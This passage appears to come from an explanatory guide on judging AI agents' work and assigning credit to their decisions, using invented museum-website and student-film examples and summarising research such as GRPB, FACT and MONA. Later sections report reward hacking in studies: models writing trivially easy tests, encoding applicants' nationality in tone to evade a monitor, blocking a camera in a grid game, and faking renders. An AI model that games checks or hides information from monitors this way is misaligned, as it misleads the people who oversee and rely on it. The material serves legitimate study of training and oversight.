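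Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the comparison rests on very few cases. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. The model is now far behind the best ones, so the rates are out of date, but tests still can't catch faults they weren't written to detect.

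METR followed this with a larger comparison in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a shared program, reviewed 296 AI-written changes mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know who had written any of them.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes the second time. They lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use, and a project's standards can change, but much of the difference probably came from judgement. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about the last details.

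METR adjusted the scores for the AI-written changes by dividing them by the 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's work, for example, its adjusted score was 34 / 68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models could revise their work after feedback, which human developers normally do.

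Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

### How to collect a verdict

The supervisor should first hide from the judges who made the work. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which version was the professional's, and this may have made them harsher on the agents. Removing names from files isn't always enough, because a familiar style can give an agent away. Afterwards, the supervisor can ask the judges to guess who made each version. If they usually guess correctly, their verdicts may partly reflect what they think of AI.

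Each judge then sees at least two versions made for the same brief, in random order, and says which is best and whether a client should accept each one. It helps to include professional work that another client has accepted. If the judges reject that work too, they may be stricter than real clients, as METR's maintainers were with the human changes.

Several people should judge the work separately before they discuss it. If each of three judges is right about whether to accept the work 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of the same AI model won't give this benefit, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

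Someone who knows the software also needs to open the source files. The other judges can assess a film without knowing how to edit one, but they can't tell whether the client will be able to change a title next year. The supervisor records every vote and the reason for it, since a majority can outvote someone who has noticed a real fault.

### Three judges and two home pages

Suppose the maritime museum has two finished versions of its website, A with a timeline and B with a map. A front-desk assistant, a curator and a local teacher each try both on a phone. None of them knows that the same agent made both versions or which one it recommended.

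| Judge | Better version | Accept A? | Accept B? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A | Yes | No | "It took me a minute to find the opening hours on the map." |
| Curator | B | Yes | Yes | "The map shows where our objects come from." |
| Teacher | A | No | No | "Two of the captions are cut off." |

Only one of the three pairs of judges agrees on which version is better. This is the lowest agreement possible when three people choose between two options, so one project is little evidence of how reliable the judges are. By majority, the museum would choose A and accept it.

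The supervisor looks at the judges' reasons before counting their votes. Anyone can check the teacher's complaint by opening A on a phone, where two captions do stop mid-sentence. The museum's brief requires that visitors be able to read all ordinary text, so A isn't ready, even though two of the three judges accepted it.

The supervisor finds in the source code that every caption sits in a box of fixed height. Shortening the two captions would make the page look right, but the next long caption would be cut off too. The agent makes the boxes grow with the text, and the teacher tries the page again and accepts it.

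The assistant's complaint about B can also be tested, because the brief allows 30 seconds to find the hours. One slow attempt isn't enough evidence, so if the museum still wanted the map, the supervisor would run the test with five visitors.

No test can show that the curator is wrong to prefer the map. The museum publishes A, and the supervisor records the 2–1 preference for it, the curator's reason for preferring the map, and the caption fault that the other two judges missed.

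## Tracing the verdict back to earlier decisions

The supervisor could easily trace the cut-off captions on the museum's website by opening the source code and finding the fixed-height boxes. A client's complaint that the club-fair film is dull is harder to trace to a decision. The supervisor needs to know whether a different interview, scene order or music would have made the film better, but has no such versions to compare.

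### What credit for one decision means

Suppose the supervisor could stop the run just before the agent picks its main interview, then let it carry on from there hundreds of times, deciding as it usually does. The finished films might average 60 points out of 100 (all the scores in this example are invented). Researchers call this average the value of the state, V(s). The state *s* is everything the agent has to work with at that moment, including the brief, the footage, the timeline and its memory of the run so far. If the agent picked the interview with the dean every time and then carried on as usual, the films might average 52. This second average is Q(s, a), where *a* is the action. The credit for the action is the difference:

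A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = 52 − 60 = −8.

This is the advantage GRPO calculates, but for a single action instead of a whole run. The −8 means only that the dean's interview is worse than what the agent would usually choose from the same footage. If every other interview were inaudible, the dean's would earn positive credit, even in a film nobody liked. The credit also depends on the agent, since one that is good at trimming long speeches loses less by choosing the dean's interview.

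Both terms are averages over possible films, most of which were never made, so they can't be determined from one finished film. Methods differ in how they make up for the missing films.

### Four ways to estimate credit

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on credit assignment for language models. GRPO takes the crudest approach, giving every action in a run the same score.

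Hindsight methods use the finished run to estimate which actions mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's own model the successful ending and has it calculate how likely each action looks given that ending. An action that looks 20% more likely than the average for that run gets 20% more credit, within set limits. This raised the success rate from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table, and from 66.1% to 73.8% in a simulated online shop.

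The wording of the question put to an AI judge makes a large difference. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, showed a judge whole recorded runs from ALFWorld. Asked whether each action had helped, the judge scored actions that completed part of the task 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than actions that changed nothing. Asked whether the task would succeed after each action, it scored them only 0.05 apart, because every action in a run has the same final outcome. Training on answers to the first question gave a success rate of 82.9%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 69.3% for training on answers to the second. A supervisor who gives an AI judge the record of how a film was made should therefore ask whether each decision helped. The answers will be harder to verify than in ALFWorld, where they can be checked against facts such as whether a mug has been heated.

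Hindsight scores are still a model's estimates of runs that never happened, and Zhang proves that a log may not contain enough information to show even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose an agent always exports outdoor footage with one program and indoor footage with another. Every export works, but the log doesn't record which kind of footage the agent had. The log would be identical whether only the first program could handle both kinds or only the second could, so it can't show which program is better.

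A third family of methods learns from many scored runs how to divide the final score among the steps. In RUDDER (2019), a model predicts the final score from the run so far, and each step's credit is the change in that prediction. If the prediction drops from 58 to 49 when the agent picks the dean, that choice gets −9. With few runs, such estimates can reward luck. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that rare actions which happened to turn out well received too much credit. If only one of four club-fair films opens with a drone shot and that film wins, the drone shot gets high credit on the evidence of one film. Their method gives less weight to actions with few examples.

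Finally, a researcher can restore a saved state, change the action and let the agent finish. Methods of this kind take the most compute, but they are the only ones that produce the runs in which the agent acted differently.

### From a ranking of films to credit for each stage

Group-relative preference backpropagation (GRPB), which Yan and colleagues used to train a video-editing agent, belongs to the third family. The agent makes several films from the same brief and footage. An AI judge scores each film from 0 to 100 after seeing the brief and frames from the finished film, but not how the agent made it.

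GRPB uses these scores only to decide which film wins each pairing, and treats a small difference as a tie. A film's advantage is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of other films. With a tie margin of 3 points, four films might compare like this:

| Film | Judge's score | Wins | Losses | Ties | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
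| C | 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 61 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

The advantages add up to zero because every win is another film's loss. A judge who scored every film ten points lower would produce the same table. If film A had scored 76, its lead over B and C would have counted as a tie, and A, B and C would each have received +1/3.

The method then estimates which parts of film A's run contributed to the win. It groups consecutive actions into segments by editing stage, such as choosing clips or adding narration. A simple model scores each segment from recorded features, including tool failures, repairs and how well the material fits the request. The average score is the model's estimate of the film's quality, and the gap between two films' averages gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the weight on each feature until the predictions fit the judge's verdicts. For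 example, if films with many repairs tend to lose, training lowers the scores of segments with repairs.

Several safeguards limit the damage from bad estimates. GRPB assigns credit using the model's weights from before it trained on the current films, so it can't memorise a verdict and return it as credit. It gives no credit until the model has trained on enough comparisons and predicts winners better than chance. It also caps each segment's share.

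Suppose film A has a budget of 0.6 to divide among four stages, the model's scores translate into shares of 4:2:1:1, and the cap is 0.25. The first stage would get 0.30 without the cap, so it gets 0.25, and the other three stages divide the remaining 0.35 in the ratio 2:1:1. Film D has a budget of −0.6, so its lowest-scoring stages take the largest penalties. If its stages had the same scores as film A's, the shares would be 1:2:4:4.

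| Stage | Film A | Film D |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing clips | +0.25 | −0.055 |
| Arranging them | +0.175 | −0.109 |
| Narration and subtitles | +0.0875 | −0.218 |
| Final checks | +0.0875 | −0.218 |

Films B and C have an advantage of zero, so their stages get no credit from the ranking.

#### How much the placement of credit helped

Yan and colleagues trained a small model with 9 billion parameters in several ways and tested each version on AgenticVBench, the set of 100 post-production tasks. The GRPB version scored 15.7%. A version that placed all the ranking credit at the end of the run scored 12.0%, and one that divided it evenly among the stages scored 11.0%. (Rewarding only automatic checks, such as whether the export worked, gave 13.7%.)

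These results seem to show that it matters which stage gets the credit, but the versions also differed in how often their runs received any. Over most of the training, 49.4% of GRPB's runs received some credit from the ranking, compared with 11.0% for the endpoint version and 0.3% for the even split, so the judge's preferences hardly reached the even-split agent. GRPB's agent also exported a valid film far more often, and only valid films can enter a ranking. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) argues that when a checker looks only at the final result of a long run, how widely credit is spread over the turns matters more than which turns receive it. It recommends a control that keeps the credits' sizes but shuffles them randomly among the turns. None of the GRPB comparisons includes this control.

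Three people also compared films without knowing which version had made them. They preferred GRPB's films to the untrained model's 67.1% of the time, to the even-split version's 55.9% and to the endpoint version's 51.6%. With 16 held-out tasks, the 51.6% result could easily be chance.

A more direct test checked whether GRPB could locate a fault. For 168 pairs of records, the researchers made one segment look worse and left the rest unchanged. GRPB's model identified the worse record 85.7% of the time, but it singled out the altered segment only 20.8% of the time, compared with 11.9% for an even split. Such rough credit may still improve an agent over thousands of films because some of the errors cancel out, but a supervisor who used it to explain one dull film would usually blame the wrong stage.

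### Trying the other choice from the same point

A good decision can also lead to a bad film through bad luck. The agent might sensibly decide to trim the dean's interview, but the editing tool might then cut it mid-word. *FACT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, separates the decision from what happened when the agent carried it out.

FACT restores a saved workspace, including its timeline, source footage and record of tool results. It runs the agent's original action and several alternatives from that point, and has the same version of the agent finish the film after each one. A judge then compares the finished films. Because everything before the action is identical, a consistent difference between the films must come from the action. Repeating the same action shows how much the outcome varies by chance.

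In symbols, the change in the expected final score has two parts:

V(after) − V(before) = [Q − V(before)] + [V(after) − Q].

The first bracket is the credit for the choice, and the second is luck. Suppose the film's expected score is 60 at this point, and deciding to trim the interview raises it to 66. The cut then goes badly, and the expected score drops to 54. The overall change is −6, but the choice contributed +6 and luck −12. A method based only on the overall change would discourage the agent from trimming interviews.

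Over a whole run, the two kinds of term add up to the difference between the film's true score and the score expected at the start. Any error by the judge is added to that difference.

Rerunning every action would cost far too much, so FACT reruns a sample and trains a second model to predict, for other actions, what the tool will return, how the workspace will change and how good the finished film will be. It tests these predictions on reruns from other videos and gives less credit where the predictions are inaccurate.

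In one example, the agent was partway through a video about the esports team Team Liquid. It could analyse the footage again, look up passages it had already identified, or start cutting a batch of clips. Looking up the passages led to the best films (+0.313 relative to the average of the three options), and cutting straight away led to the worst (−0.313). FACT predicted +0.302 for looking up the passages and −0.141 for cutting, so it identified the best action but underestimated the harm from cutting too soon.

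#### Accurate credit from a very small test

When an action had a strong effect, FACT's model was right 92.3% of the time about whether it would help or hurt. A simpler estimator, which predicts the final score without predicting what the tool will do, was right 73.3% of the time. An appendix gives 76.9% for the simpler estimator, and 92.3% and 76.9% would fit a test with only 13 strong effects, where FACT's model got 12 right and the simpler estimator got 10. The test used five source videos, and the statistical intervals for the difference between the estimators' errors include zero. Both estimators chose the same best action every time, so using the more accurate one wouldn't have changed any decisions. With smaller models, FACT got the direction of the effect right only 56.5% and 58.1% of the time.

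The films improved modestly. On 337 requests for edits of about 30 seconds, FACT raised the average score from 2.09 out of 5 for the untrained model to 2.21. Human editors averaged 3.20 on a small selection of the tasks, so training closed roughly a tenth of the gap. On AgenticVBench, FACT scored 15.2% and GRPB scored 14.3%. But GRPB scored 15.7% in its own paper, so a difference of about one point could be variation between training runs.

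### Do reruns agree with each other?

Methods that rerun decisions treat the results as the truth about how much credit each decision deserves. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) tested that assumption on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, using one model with 7 billion parameters. The study took 172 decisions from 43 runs. For each decision, the agent finished the task 16 times after its original action and 16 times after each of four alternatives. A second, independent batch repeated the process, for a total of 27,520 reruns.

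The two batches agreed fairly well on the size of the effects (correlation 0.736) but much less on how to rank the decisions by importance (0.330). Both correlations were 0.236 with one rerun per action, so increasing to 16 reruns improved agreement on size far more than agreement on ranking.

A few large effects can produce a high correlation in size even if the remaining decisions are in nearly random order. That probably happened here, since only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. If most steps in a run hardly matter, their ranking is mostly noise. The order was more stable within a single run, where the batches agreed on 103 of the 150 untied pairs of decisions.

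Zhang then tested whether credit scores help someone decide where to step in. In each of 30 failed runs, Zhang used a hindsight score to choose one of four points, then used a first batch of reruns to find which alternative action worked best there. In a second batch, switching to that action raised success by 8.54 percentage points over repeating the original action at the same point. The score's advantage over choosing a point at random and following the same procedure was 3.33 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +13. The score may have helped, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. Most of the benefit could have come from trying several actions and keeping the best.

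This was a simulation with a small model and an exact test of success. A film is likely to be harder because its judges disagree and each rerun takes much longer than a household chore. FACT repeated each action only two to four times, compared with 16 here. FACT's predictive model pools the results from many decisions, which should reduce the noise, but a supervisor looking at one decision can't do this.

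#### Stronger models on office tasks

An October 2026 test had better results. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and handling recalls. Thirteen leading models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. The original agent then continued the run five times from the replacement and five times from its own action.

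The best model's replacements raised success by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. The comparison with the original action was essential because 27.7% of runs succeeded when the researchers restarted them at a random step without changing anything. A supervisor who changes one decision, reruns a project once and gets a better result may just have seen the agent do better on a second try.

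The choice of step seemed to matter more here than in the household tasks. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to change the last step, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1. This doesn't contradict Zhang's result, because the last step isn't chosen at random.

One failed run also shows why looking for a single decisive mistake can be misleading, because a change at either of two points could have saved it. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email, and their versions led to success in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the original. Two models went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order it had skipped, which raised the number of successes from none out of five to three. Another model changed a refund just before the email, and successes fell from three to none.

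A model that explains failures well may not be the best at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45.2 points to 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run, without knowing whether the run would fail. It often intervened too early, and the agent made the same mistake later. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

### Judging a decision without the result

People also have trouble assigning credit, because they tend to judge a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which they told students about other people's medical decisions and gambles and how they had turned out. The students rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the result was good, even though they knew they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations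 of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first of these studies with 692 people instead of 20 and found the same bias.

Hindsight bias is the feeling afterwards that the result was predictable all along. It is related to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two affect people's judgements independently, so a reviewer who remembers how uncertain things were may still be too harsh on a decision that went badly.

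A supervisor who knows that the client hated the film is likely to find fault with the agent's choice of interview, whatever the agent knew at the time. Zhang's survey separates decision errors, where the agent had the information it needed and chose badly, from information gaps, where it couldn't have known. Suppose the agent chose the dean's interview because the transcript read well, but a drum group was playing behind her. If the workspace contained an analysis of the sound, the agent made a decision error, because it should have read the analysis. If the agent had no way to check the sound, this was an information gap, and it needs a better tool. Criticising its choice won't help.

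One precaution is to show the decision to someone who hasn't heard the verdict. That person sees the brief, the options and what the agent knew at the time, and says which interview they would have chosen. Withholding the result helps them judge whether the agent chose sensibly, but they would need the result to judge whether the choice damaged the film, because the consequences are the evidence. The result is also informative when the record is incomplete. The students in Baron and Hershey's study had no reason to learn anything from the outcome, but a supervisor who can't see everything the agent saw may learn from a bad film that there was a warning somewhere.

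### Rerunning one or two choices

Crayotter logged an average of 221 events per run. Testing one alternative to each event, with five reruns of the alternative and five of the original, would require 2,210 films. A supervisor can make perhaps ten or twenty, so most of the work is choosing what to test.

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a way to do this with fewer reruns when training agents. A scoring model picks out steps where the agent's action looks poor and an expert model's alternative looks good. The method then carries out only those alternatives and keeps the ones that turn a failure into a success. For a film, the supervisor can draw up the shortlist from the client's remark and the record of the run. Given the household results, the supervisor should treat that list as a guess until the reruns are done.

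Reruns from early in a project are easy to misread because the agent also makes every later decision again. An early step can therefore seem to have caused a problem that came from a later one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by looking for the last decision that still makes a clear difference when the agent makes it again. Suppose the club-fair film was dull, and the agent goes back to four points in the project and finishes the film 20 times from each (the numbers are invented).

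| Decision the agent makes again | Good films out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Which footage to use | 9 |
| Which interview to feature | 10 |
| Which music to add | 1 |
| How to balance the sound | 1 |

Once the agent had chosen this interview, the film was nearly always dull. The choice of footage looks almost as important, but only because changing the footage gave the agent another chance to choose the interview.

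The supervisor can see this with fewer than 80 films by comparing those made from two saved versions of the project, one from just before the agent chose the interview and one from just after. If films from the earlier version are often good and films from the later one rarely are, the choice of interview is the likely cause. If both sets are often good, the original film probably turned out badly by chance. If both are usually dull, the problem probably arose earlier, perhaps in the footage or the brief.

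Sometimes two decisions spoil a film together. A long interview may drag only when it is set to slow music, so changing either one would fix the problem. Blaming each decision for the whole problem counts the damage twice. Shah's method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages each decision's effect over the possible combinations of decisions. Here it would assign half the blame to each. In a synthetic test with a known answer, it recovered nearly equal shares (0.44 and 0.45). For the film, the supervisor can make whichever change is easier, probably the music.

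#### Making the comparison fair

A rerun has to restore what the agent remembered as well as its files. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both. It also gives the agent notes from the abandoned attempt, such as ideas that turned out to be wrong. These notes help with repairing a film, but they could also improve every later decision, so a supervisor who wants to know whether the interview was at fault should leave them out. The supervisor also shouldn't tell the agent that the client was bored.

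The rerun also mustn't repeat anything that affects the outside world. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) warns that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a realistic substitute. For the museum, this would mean a copy of the ticket system that takes no real money and an email tool that sends nothing.

Stopping each rerun at a rough cut, before the narration and music are added, saves time. But as the FACT paper points out, an early cutoff measures the effect only at that stage. An interview that drags in a rough cut may work well with music under it.

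For the club fair, suppose the supervisor goes back to the version from just before the agent chose whom to interview. The agent makes five films with the dean and five with a student from the chess club. Someone who doesn't know about the complaint watches them in pairs, one of each kind in random order, and picks the better film each time. The student films win four of the five pairs. If the choice of interview made no difference, the student films would win at least four pairs about 19% of the time, and all five about 3% of the time. Four wins is only weak evidence against the dean. It would justify delivering the best student film and adding "prefer students to officials" to the next brief as a suggestion, but not a rule banning deans from every film.

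## Choosing whether to reward steps, results or both

A supervisor who adds "prefer students to officials" to the next brief can delete the line if the advice turns out to be bad. Training is harder to undo, because it changes how the agent edits every later film. Whoever trains the agent has to decide whether to reward the finished film, the decisions that led to it, or both. Researchers first compared these options on school mathematics, where steps are clearly right or wrong, which is rarely true of editing decisions.

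### Two experiments on mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained some versions of a language model on grade-school problems using only whether their final answers were right, and trained others to imitate full solutions written by people. Each version attempted each problem 96 times, and either a vote or a reward model chose among the attempts. Uesato and colleagues counted wrong answers and had people look for wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

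| How the model learned | What chose among the attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | The most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | The most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | A reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | A reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

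Rewarding models only for correct final answers produced almost as many right answers as training them to imitate whole solutions, and it needed one to four tokens of labelling per question instead of hundreds. But more of the right answers rested on bad reasoning. One model correctly found that someone who uses 6 face masks a day needs 12 for two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the difference in bad reasoning is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. In one set of results, 7.9% of solutions counted as having a wrong step if both raters had to identify it, and 31.7% if only one did.

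The reward model trained only on final answers was a good judge of steps. It agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model against this reward model instead of directly on right answers, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn to predict right answers by spotting right steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. For example, a film can easily succeed despite a badly chosen interview.

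*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used harder problems and collected 800,000 labels on individual steps. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Both chose from the same large set of attempts, and neither was used to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore shows that step labels make a reward model better at judging mathematical solutions, but it did not test whether rewarding steps makes a model better at solving the problems itself.

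Both studies could collect step labels because math problems have right answers. Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw a correct solution and marked the first step that was false or that the model would have to undo to solve the problem. Even so, the researchers discarded about 20% of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or problems were ambiguous. Nearly every design decision in the club-fair film would pass the annotators' test. Opening with a drone shot, for example, involves no false statement, and almost any opening can still lead to a good film.

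*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a trainer working with agents usually has to estimate whether an action was right from how the run turned out. A step reward estimated this way is an assessment of the result, divided among the steps, as in GRPB and FACT.

### Why reward steps at all

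On long tasks, rewarding only results may provide no training signal. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled a small model's attempts at several long tasks and found that 96.5% failed. In 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare, every run failed, so no run scored better than another and the model learned nothing from the group. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed runs still carried useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress. Films are a less extreme case because a judge can rank four bad ones, but only if the agent exported them.

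*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) makes a broader argument for supervising steps. Some results arrive too late to learn from, or nobody can measure them well, so a system that learns only from results will be weakest on that kind of work. It will also learn whatever earns good scores, whether or not anyone understands why. If people supervise steps they understand, they have a reason to trust the result before it arrives. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that people can recognise a good step. Uesato and colleagues note that this can be demanding, since a trainer can reward chip designs by measuring their size and power use, but rewarding the design steps takes an expert in chip layout.

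Step rewards can also reduce the reward for some shortcuts. An agent that models a bathroom badly and fakes the render could get full marks from a judge who sees only the picture. If half the reward depended on the geometry, and someone checked the geometry before the agent made any pictures, the agent could get at most the other half by faking the render.

### What agents may learn instead

Anyone who rewards steps has to decide what a good step looks like, and may then penalize good work that takes another route. For example, a trainer scoring each round of Anthropic's art museum site would probably have marked down the switch from a polished page to the gallery.

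Signs of diligence may also be a less reliable guide to good work than they seem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, had an AI model label 24 features of coding agents' runs, most of them faults. On benchmarks, where unit tests decide success, runs with faults such as insufficient testing succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often. On real projects, where success meant that people merged the code or kept it, the links between faults and failure were weaker and less consistent. Models trained only on benchmark runs to predict success did no better than chance on real projects. This is partly because merging is a noisy sign of quality, but a trainer who rewarded the habits linked to benchmark success still couldn't count on getting work that people keep.

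*VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents can also learn to exploit flaws in a model that scores their steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* avoids this by having software check each step against a contract specifying the kind of output the step must return. Such a check is hard to exploit, but it would accept a dull interview as readily as a lively one.

### Approving a step before its results are in

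Suppose an agent writes the checklist for the museum's home page and then builds the page, much as Anthropic's generator proposed how the evaluator could check its work. The museum rates the checklist, and a judge later scores the page against it. All the scores are invented.

| Checklist | Museum's rating of the checklist | Page's score against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 7 | 6 | 13 |
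| Easy | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, so it favours the easy checklist. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose giving a step no credit for later rewards. Their method would train the checklist step only on the museum's rating, which is 7 for the thorough checklist and 5 for the easy one, and would train the building step separately on its own score.

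For the step at time *t*, ordinary training maximises

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

usually with later rewards counting for less. MONA maximises

r(t) + a(t),

where *a(t)* is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how much the step will help the rest of the project, but without seeing what actually follows. An agent can still learn to plan ahead this way, as long as the overseer can see in advance why the plan is good.

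#### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA, using the same rewards for both. In the test closest to the checklist example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. The code earned a reward for passing the tests, and the tests earned a reward for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its scores rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of better tests. MONA led to lower scores but better code.

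In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way stopped mentioning nationality but still scored higher than should have been possible without using it. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

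The monitor contributed little to this. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same.

The third test was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected this. An agent trained to maximize long-term reward learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both blocks in, while the MONA agent pushed in one and stopped.

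#### What MONA gives up

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because that helped the copy. FACT also scores a decision by finishing the film from that point, so it doesn't offer this protection, though its credit may be accurate.

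MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues mention move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA might have prevented the art museum's gallery in the same way.

MONA also doesn't stop a shortcut that fits inside one step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Trainers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge. If one step is "build the whole site", the method does nothing. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. Their language-model tests had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about a run with 221 events.

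### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Sometimes a trainer wants to judge only the finished work but help the agent learn faster. Bonuses for progress can help, but the obvious approach, giving a bonus each time the agent completes a stage, lets it earn points by repeating work. Suppose making a film has three stages (choosing clips, making a rough cut, and adding sound and titles) and the agent gets 10 points whenever it completes one. It can then delete the rough cut, make it again and collect another 10.

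Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The trainer gives every state of the project a progress value, Φ, and pays the change in that value:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here *s* is the state before an action, *s′* is the state after it, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 0 at the start and 10, 20 and 30 after the three stages. Delivering the film ends the run and sets Φ back to 0. One agent works straight through, and another deletes and remakes its rough cut five times.

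| | Straight through | Five remakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for the film | 60 | 50 |
| Bonuses at 10 points per completed stage | 30 | 80 |
| Total with those bonuses | 90 | 130 |
| Bonuses using Φ | 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 = 0 | 0 |
| Total with bonuses using Φ | 60 | 50 |

Training favours the worse film under the simple bonus. Φ subtracts 10 points for each deletion and restores them for each remake, so the better film still scores higher.

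This works for any Φ. Over a run of *T* actions, each bonus adds a term that the next one subtracts, which leaves

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

Every run starts from the same brief, and Φ is zero at the end, so the bonuses change every run's total by the same amount. With γ at 0.9, for example, the four bonuses are 9, 8, 7 and −30. Discounted to the start, they come to 9 + 7.2 + 5.67 − 21.87 = 0. The bonuses can still speed up learning, because the agent gets credit for the rough cut when it makes it, long before the verdict. A poor choice of Φ can slow learning, but it can't make a worse way of working earn the highest total.

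The same guarantee preserves the verdict's faults. If the judge accepts fake renders, faking them still earns as much reward as before, and the agent may learn to do it sooner. Unlike MONA, which is meant to change what the agent learns, this kind of bonus is meant to leave it unchanged. A trainer can therefore use Φ if they trust the final judge, but otherwise needs a different reward.

TRCA applies a related rule to rubrics. Before training, an AI model writes rubric items for each type of task, covering useful evidence, completed operations and invalid actions. The agent earns one part of the reward every time an action meets a positive item. Zhang and colleagues added another part that the agent earns only when it meets an item for the first time in the run. Unlike Ng and colleagues' bonus, this added reward isn't taken back at the end. That helps when nearly every run fails, but it also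 means that an unnecessary rubric item can change what the agent learns to do.

### Letting steps adjust the verdict

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use information about steps only to divide the credit from the result among them. Their method, TASPO, extracts advice from successful runs and measures how much more likely each of the agent's actions becomes when the model is given that advice. Suppose a run has an advantage of +20 and the method gives its four actions weights of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented figures). The actions get 24, 22, 18 and 16, which still average 20. In a failed run, actions whose likelihood rises more get smaller penalties, but never a reward.

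On the household tasks in ALFWorld, a small model succeeded 21.9% of the time before training. It reached 28.1% when it learned only to imitate what it would have done with extra guidance, 74.2% when it learned only from results, and 86.3% with TASPO. On questions that required searching for information, imitation alone cut the model's accuracy from 31.7% to zero. These results show that one kind of step signal can work poorly by itself, but Yang and colleagues didn't test people's ratings of steps.

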